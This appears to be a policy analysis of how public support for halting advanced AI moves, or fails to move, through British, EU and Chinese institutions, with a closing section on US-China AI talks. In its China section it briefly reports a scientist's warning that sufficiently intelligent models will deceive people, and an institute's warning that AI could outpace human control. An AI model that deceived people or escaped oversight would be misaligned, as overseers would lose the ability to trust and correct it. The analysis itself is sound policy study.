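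When time runs out, an official reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and one MP can stop any of them by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records several bills being put off this way in quick succession. A bill that reaches debate can still fail if opponents keep talking until the sitting ends. To force a vote, its supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote for ending the debate, which is more than the number of MPs and peers who signed the letter to Burnham.

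The bill almost certainly made no progress on 13 November. Press reports of the evidence Burnham gave MPs about AI two weeks later don't mention the bill, which would be very strange if the Commons had just approved a ban on superintelligence in principle.

Governments can get their own bills through far more easily, because a majority makes a bill likely to pass. In April 2025 Parliament took one day to pass a law letting ministers take control of steelworks, because the government feared that a plant's owner would shut down its furnaces. Such speed is exceptional. LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act took 14 months with government support, and quotes Jones, a minister, as saying that the Online Safety Act took eight years.

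The government could also add a measure to a bill already before Parliament. The proposed shutdown powers had a better chance than Sobel's bill because they were amendments to a government bill that is likely to become law. The Lords can vote for such an amendment against ministers' wishes, but the government can then use its Commons majority to remove it. The Lords can usually delay a bill for about a year, though they rarely do so over a single amendment.

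This control over the timetable also explains why a British government can ignore majority support for a halt with little immediate risk. Its own MPs would have to rebel to make it act, and voters can't vote on a halt separately from everything else the government does. This fits Soroka and Wlezien's finding that British policy follows opinion less closely than American policy.

### Burnham's Manchester compact

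On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI safety at its summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can intervene.
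- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. None of the guardrails requires a halt. Read strictly, the first would forbid any system that people can't control, much as a conditional ban would. But Burnham hasn't said what should happen if a company can't meet that standard, so a government could sign the compact and still let development continue.

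Expert advice clearly influenced his statement. The day before, the AI Security Institute had sent him a letter warning that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's director and research director wrote that there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

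However, the letter can't be the reason Burnham chose the G20, because he had announced more than two months earlier that he would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported the announcement in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* on 22 September, 11 days after the MPs and peers had asked him to use the presidency this way and a week after the POLITICO poll. Sobel had argued for it in July. The institute could have advised Burnham privately before the announcement, but the public record fits political pressure at least as well.

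Burnham told the committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the political salience of AI had grown since he became prime minister in July. He could have meant its importance to voters or its prominence in Westminster or the news.

Public opinion and expert advice are hard to separate because both followed the same events. After the incidents and warnings of July to September, a cyberattack in November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. Voters and experts could have become more worried independently of each other.

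Public opinion seems to have influenced how much attention AI received more than it influenced the remedy, and the best evidence is what he proposed. Public concern may have helped make AI a priority, but he didn't adopt the pause that about half of Britons preferred. His guardrails are closer to expert concerns about control and testing, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards for the G20 to discuss. The reported passages of its letter don't recommend a halt either.

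The compact also depends on governments that British voters can't influence. The G20, whose members include the United States and China, works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. In its report on Burnham's evidence, Associated Press (2026) contrasted his position with that of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the November 2027 summit. Yet Mondaq doesn't expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, before late 2027. Ministers can introduce a bill sooner, and EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports plans for new cybersecurity legislation.

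### Who can propose a halt in the European Union

No member of the European Parliament can do what Sobel did, because the Commission alone can propose most EU laws, including one on AI. It has 27 members, one nominated by each country's government, and the Parliament approves them together. Once the Commission has proposed a law, two institutions must agree on the text:

- **The European Parliament**, whose 720 members EU citizens elect every five years.
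- **The Council**, made up of ministers from national governments. A law normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

France, Germany and Spain, the three EU members in the POLITICO poll, have about 45% of the EU's population. Even if all three governments backed a halt, they would need at least 12 others, with about another 20% of the population, to pass it in the Council. Nobody has asked POLITICO's question in the other 24 countries.

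The European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law if a majority of all its members, 361, vote for the request. The Commission must give reasons if it refuses. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in 2019 to answer such requests with legislation if the EU had the power to act and the measure was proportionate. Her promise isn't legally enforceable, but it gives a majority in the Parliament more influence than the treaties do.

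National parliaments in the EU have less freedom to restrict AI than their voters may expect. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, is meant to create one set of rules for the whole European market. According to its preamble, the Act prevents member countries from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows them to. If the German parliament banned the development of more powerful AI, companies could challenge the ban as a breach of EU law. Germany might defend it on grounds of national security, which remains a national responsibility, but the outcome would be uncertain.

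A German who wants a pause has to persuade the national government to raise the matter in Brussels, or vote in the next European election, in 2029, for members of the European Parliament who will. Either way, the request reaches the Commission as one demand among many. The Commission has not proposed a halt, so the Parliament and Council have had no such law to vote on.

### What a million signatures can achieve

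EU citizens can also address the Commission directly through a European Citizens' Initiative. Organisers from at least seven member countries register a proposal and have 12 months to collect one million signatures. They must also reach a minimum number of signatures in at least seven countries. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by 720, so the minimum for Germany, which has 96 seats, is 69,120.

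If the organisers succeed, they present their proposal to the Commission and at a hearing in the Parliament. Within six months the Commission must explain what it will do, if anything, but it doesn't have to propose a law.

A successful initiative shows that enough people care to sign and that somebody has organised them. It doesn't show majority support, because a million people are only about 0.2% of the EU's population.

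Earlier initiatives suggest how the Commission might treat one on AI. In 2017 more than a million people asked it to ban the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission refused to propose a ban but did propose stricter rules on publishing the safety studies behind such products, and these became law in 2019. About 1.4 million people signed another initiative to end caged farming. In 2021 the Commission promised to propose a phase-out by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline.

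The glyphosate case is the closer parallel to halting advanced AI, because the organisers wanted to ban a product that an industry valued and whose risks experts disputed. They got transparency rules instead of a ban. An initiative to ban superintelligence could similarly end in new reporting duties for AI companies.

### What the Commission can already do

The EU already has powers over advanced AI that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose risks to society as a whole, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold, but crossing it would trigger a pause rather than safety duties.

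The Commission can demand information from a developer, have experts evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

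Removing a model from the market doesn't necessarily halt development, because the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. A company in California could keep training a more powerful model without selling it in Europe, so European enforcement would change its plans only if it needed European customers.

A voluntary code, which the Commission published in 2025 to help developers follow the Act, comes closer to a halt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The signatories agreed to continue developing a model only if they judged its risks to society acceptable. This resembles a conditional pause for one company at a time, but each company sets its own standard and is the first to judge whether it has met it.

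While the Commission gained these powers, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before companies were due to start meeting the main duties for high-risk AI. The duties for uses such as hiring or assessing creditworthiness now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

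The delay shows that public opinion didn't determine the direction of policy, since majorities in all seven EU countries YouGov surveyed in 2025 had put regulation first. It isn't evidence that the EU has moved further from a halt, because it didn't weaken the rules for the most powerful models.

The original AI Act took more than three years to become law after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, while the Omnibus that amended it took about eight months. The EU can act quickly when the Commission, the governments and the Parliament agree that a change is urgent, so complicated procedures alone don't explain why there is no proposal for a halt.

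### Where public support is lost

Public support for a halt meets its main obstacle at a different point in each system.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the agenda | The government, except on a few Fridays | The Commission |
| Who must agree | The Commons; the Lords can usually only delay | The Parliament and the Council |
| Direct request by citizens | A petition; at 100,000 signatures Parliament considers a debate | A Citizens' Initiative; at one million the Commission must reply |
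| Power to stop the release of a dangerous model | None for regulators | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Proposal for a halt | Sobel's bill, without government support | None from the Commission |

In Britain, the demand for a halt reached Parliament as a complete bill with supporters in several parties, but the government did not put it on its agenda. If Burnham changed his mind, the Commons could probably pass the bill within months, so his position is the one campaigners most need to change. Supporters of a halt can threaten to vote against Labour at the next general election, due by 2029, but the threat will work only if enough of them would do so.

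In the EU, public demand for a halt stalls earlier than in Britain, between national publics and the Commission. Spanish voters can't remove the Commission in a national election, and a Spanish government that adopted their view would still be one of 27. European elections usually turn on national politics, so their results reveal little about what voters think of any single EU policy. Campaigners would need to build support in many countries at once, including countries where nobody has yet measured support.

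The EU would have less to do than Britain after a political decision, because it already has a legal category for the most powerful models and an office that supervises them. It could amend the AI Act to require companies to get approval before training such a model. Britain would first have to give a regulator the power to inspect such models.

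## How public opinion reaches policy in China

Chinese voters cannot replace the national government, and no party may campaign against the Communist Party's AI policy. Officials are not obliged to do what most people prefer, but they have ways to learn what people want. Regulators publish draft rules and invite comments, and citizens can petition government offices or complain on official websites. Officials also monitor what people write online, and they worry about protests.

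In 2007 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered local governments to become more transparent, and most of them set up websites with forums for questions and complaints. Staff typically send regular summaries of the complaints to the county's top officials, according to *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016). The paper also cites a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals, in which about 10% of residents had made a complaint or suggestion to their local government. Of those, 55% said they had received help.

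Officials have a reason to leave criticism online, because it shows them where policies are failing. In studies from 2013 and 2014, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors targeted posts about real-world collective action, such as protests, more than criticism of the government. Censors may be stricter now, but if they still make this distinction, complaining about AI is much safer than organising against it.

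Protest may have influenced at least one major national policy. In late 2022 people in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. The virus was already spreading faster than officials could contain it and the economy was weak, so the protests were probably not the only cause.

### An experiment with 2,103 county governments

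Chen and colleagues tested what makes local officials answer a citizen. They posted a request for help on the websites of 2,103 counties in the name of an invented man. He and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. The local residential committee had told him he was not eligible for Dibao, a cash benefit for households with very low incomes, and he asked the county to help him get it.

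Each county received one of four versions, chosen at random. The versions differed only in a short passage before the final request.

| What the man added | Posts | Counties that replied | Difference from no addition (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32% | – |
| Others around him have the same problem, and they will work out what to do together if the county can't help | 525 | 42% | +10 points (4 to 16) |
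| He will have to report the problem to higher officials | 531 | 40% | +8 points (2 to 14) |
| He is a long-standing party member who has always followed its leadership | 528 | 36% | +4 points (−2 to 10) |

Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by about a third. Most people who commented on the design beforehand had expected such mild wording to have no detectable effect. Threatening to go to higher officials worked about as well, and the 2-point difference could be chance. Expressing loyalty to the Party had no clear effect.

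The threat of collective action also raised the share of counties that replied publicly, from 21% to 32%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply lets officials reassure a whole group of unhappy people at once, while a private reply to one person who threatens to complain to the officials' superiors keeps the bad news from spreading.

Some replies were little help, telling the man only that he had left out his address. Among all counties, including those where the researchers could not post, the share that gave detailed information rose from 12.7% without a threat to 18.6% with the threat of collective action.

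These results may not apply to national technology policy. The man wanted a benefit that already existed, and Chen and colleagues deliberately left out demands for a change of policy. An official can answer him in a few minutes, whereas a halt would disrupt an industry that the leadership considers essential. Citizens can also complain to a county official's superiors, who can damage the official's career, but the national leaders who would decide on a halt have no superiors.

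National leaders have reason to fear collective action, but concern about superintelligence is unlikely to cause it. Unemployed neighbours know what they lack and can gather outside a county office, whereas people who fear a future AI system are scattered across the country and want something no local official could give them.

Evidence about national policy is less direct. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rory Truex, which found signs that proposals by members of China's national legislature reflected citizens' policy preferences. This could be because the members listen to the public or because the state influences what both groups think.

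### Public comment on the rules for human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and asked for public comment, as Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) reported. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, list its main demands:

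- Companies must remind users to take a break after two hours.
- A human must take over the conversation if a user clearly brings up self-harm.
- Children and elderly people must name a guardian or emergency contact when they register.
- Companies need each user's separate consent before training models on that person's conversations.

Parents in China have long worried about children's screen time, and the state already limits how long minors may play video games. But officials seem to have drafted the rules on AI companions mainly in response to expert concern about events abroad, before much public pressure or any scandal over AI companions at home. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy circles frequently cited an American case, in which a mother sued Character.ai after her teenage son's suicide. A Chinese standards body then listed addiction to human-like AI among the risks in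 its September 2025 safety framework.

The 30-day comment period ended on 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. On 10 April the regulator and four other government bodies issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The four included the economic planning commission and the industry ministry, both of which have an interest in the growth of AI companies.

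Public comments have not been shown to have changed the draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists, so the regulator probably received strong objections. Singer and Sheehan thought the consent requirement was the most likely to be weakened or removed, because almost all the companies train their models on users' conversations. But weaker consent rules would be poor evidence of public influence, since they would benefit companies at the expense of users' control over their data. Chinese regulators rarely publish the comments they receive, which makes it hard to trace a change to the people who asked for it.

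China's rules on generative AI changed after consultation in 2023, in ways that helped developers. The April draft made companies responsible for guaranteeing the accuracy of their training data. The final version, issued in July, required them to take effective measures to improve it, and exempted systems they don't offer to the public. Consultation can evidently soften an AI rule, but tightening one into a halt would mean overruling the companies, which have the most reason to comment and the expertise to do it well.

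### Superintelligence in state media and official speeches

Chinese state media have published serious warnings about superintelligence alongside their optimistic reports on AI. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) carried excerpts from an interview with Zeng Yi, the researcher behind the 2023 survey on the open letter. The interviewer was a commentator for the party's *People's Daily*. An editor's note mentioned the international call for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence and added that the views were not necessarily China Daily's.

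Zeng argued that a superintelligent system could be impossible to understand and hard to control, and that small differences between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. He thought the usual method of teaching models human values, in which people rate their answers, would probably fail for superintelligence. He said it is "better to slow down a bit" and make safety the first priority. The published excerpts do not call for a pause or a ban, but Zeng went further elsewhere by signing the 2023 open letter.

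The interview shows that warnings of catastrophe can be published in China, at least when a scientist at a state academy makes them and praises the government's proposals for international cooperation, as Zeng did. It doesn't show that a journalist could call for a halt that the leadership opposed. China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreign readers, so the interview is weak evidence of what most people in China read about superintelligence.

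Senior officials also speak about loss of control, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments.

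The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt, chose these statements to show that China might cooperate. Even so, none of the officials it quotes proposes stopping development now. A stop button, like the emergency shutdown powers proposed in Britain, would not halt development. China also risks little by calling for global rules while the United States rejects them.

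Scientists with links to the state have been more explicit about the danger. China founded an AI safety institute in June 2025, and the institute's leaders include Zeng, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. That month Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and called for attention to "existential risks". At an event with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. These scientists have better access to officials than ordinary citizens, but their warnings have so far led only to talk of testing and human control, as the AI Security Institute's warnings did in Britain.

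### Whether optimism removes the pressure for a halt

Chinese leaders face little visible pressure to halt advanced AI. Public optimism about AI is only part of the reason, since many of the Chinese respondents who supported a pause in 2023 and 2024 also expected AI to do good. A British supporter of a pause can join a campaign that drafts bills and lobbies MPs, but organising such a campaign against national policy in China would be risky.

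Average opinion also matters less in China than the chance that a particular group will cause trouble. Suppose 95% of a city's million residents like driverless taxis, but 20,000 drivers fear for their income. The drivers could still protest outside the city government, and the experiment suggests that officials would pay attention. But officials could satisfy them by limiting the number of driverless taxis, which would not affect the training of more powerful models. Anger about jobs could therefore lead to many restrictions on AI before it led to a halt.

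Officials may also misjudge how much the public supports a halt. If people hide their views from pollsters because those views contradict official policy, they may also hide them from government monitors.

### Whether the leadership could order a halt alone

The leadership could probably order a halt without public support. It needs no opposition votes, and it has shut down profitable businesses before. In July 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out much of a large industry within months. Some tutoring continued illegally, but training the most advanced AI requires large data centres, which are much easier to find than private tutors.

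Public resistance would also be weaker than it was to the lockdowns, because people could keep using the chatbots they already have. AI companies and local governments that have invested in AI would have more reason to resist. Over several years, a halt could become unpopular if people blamed it for slow growth or lost jobs. The claim that leaders could impose a halt "whatever the public thinks" is therefore more convincing for a short pause than for a permanent ban.

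China's leaders could order a halt without popular demand, but their decision would then depend on how dangerous they judge advanced AI to be and on what the United States does. Singer and Sheehan describe a three-year trend of regulators simplifying compliance for AI companies to avoid damaging China's competitiveness. This suggests the leaders don't yet consider the danger great enough to justify falling behind.

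A joint halt would mean China didn't have to stop alone, but it could preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief would give Chinese leaders a reason to refuse a joint halt, though they might find one more attractive if they expected American chip restrictions to widen the gap.

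### The dialogue with the United States

Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations. After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

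The American announcement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's term for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical Chinese announcement that calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement mentions a pause or a ban.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report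 serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told the regional summit there the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI. Three days before the meeting, Trump's government had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

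Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A halt would be harder to monitor, because each country would need to know what the other's companies were training.

The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published results by the end of the month. McGuire thinks the modest September agreements may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
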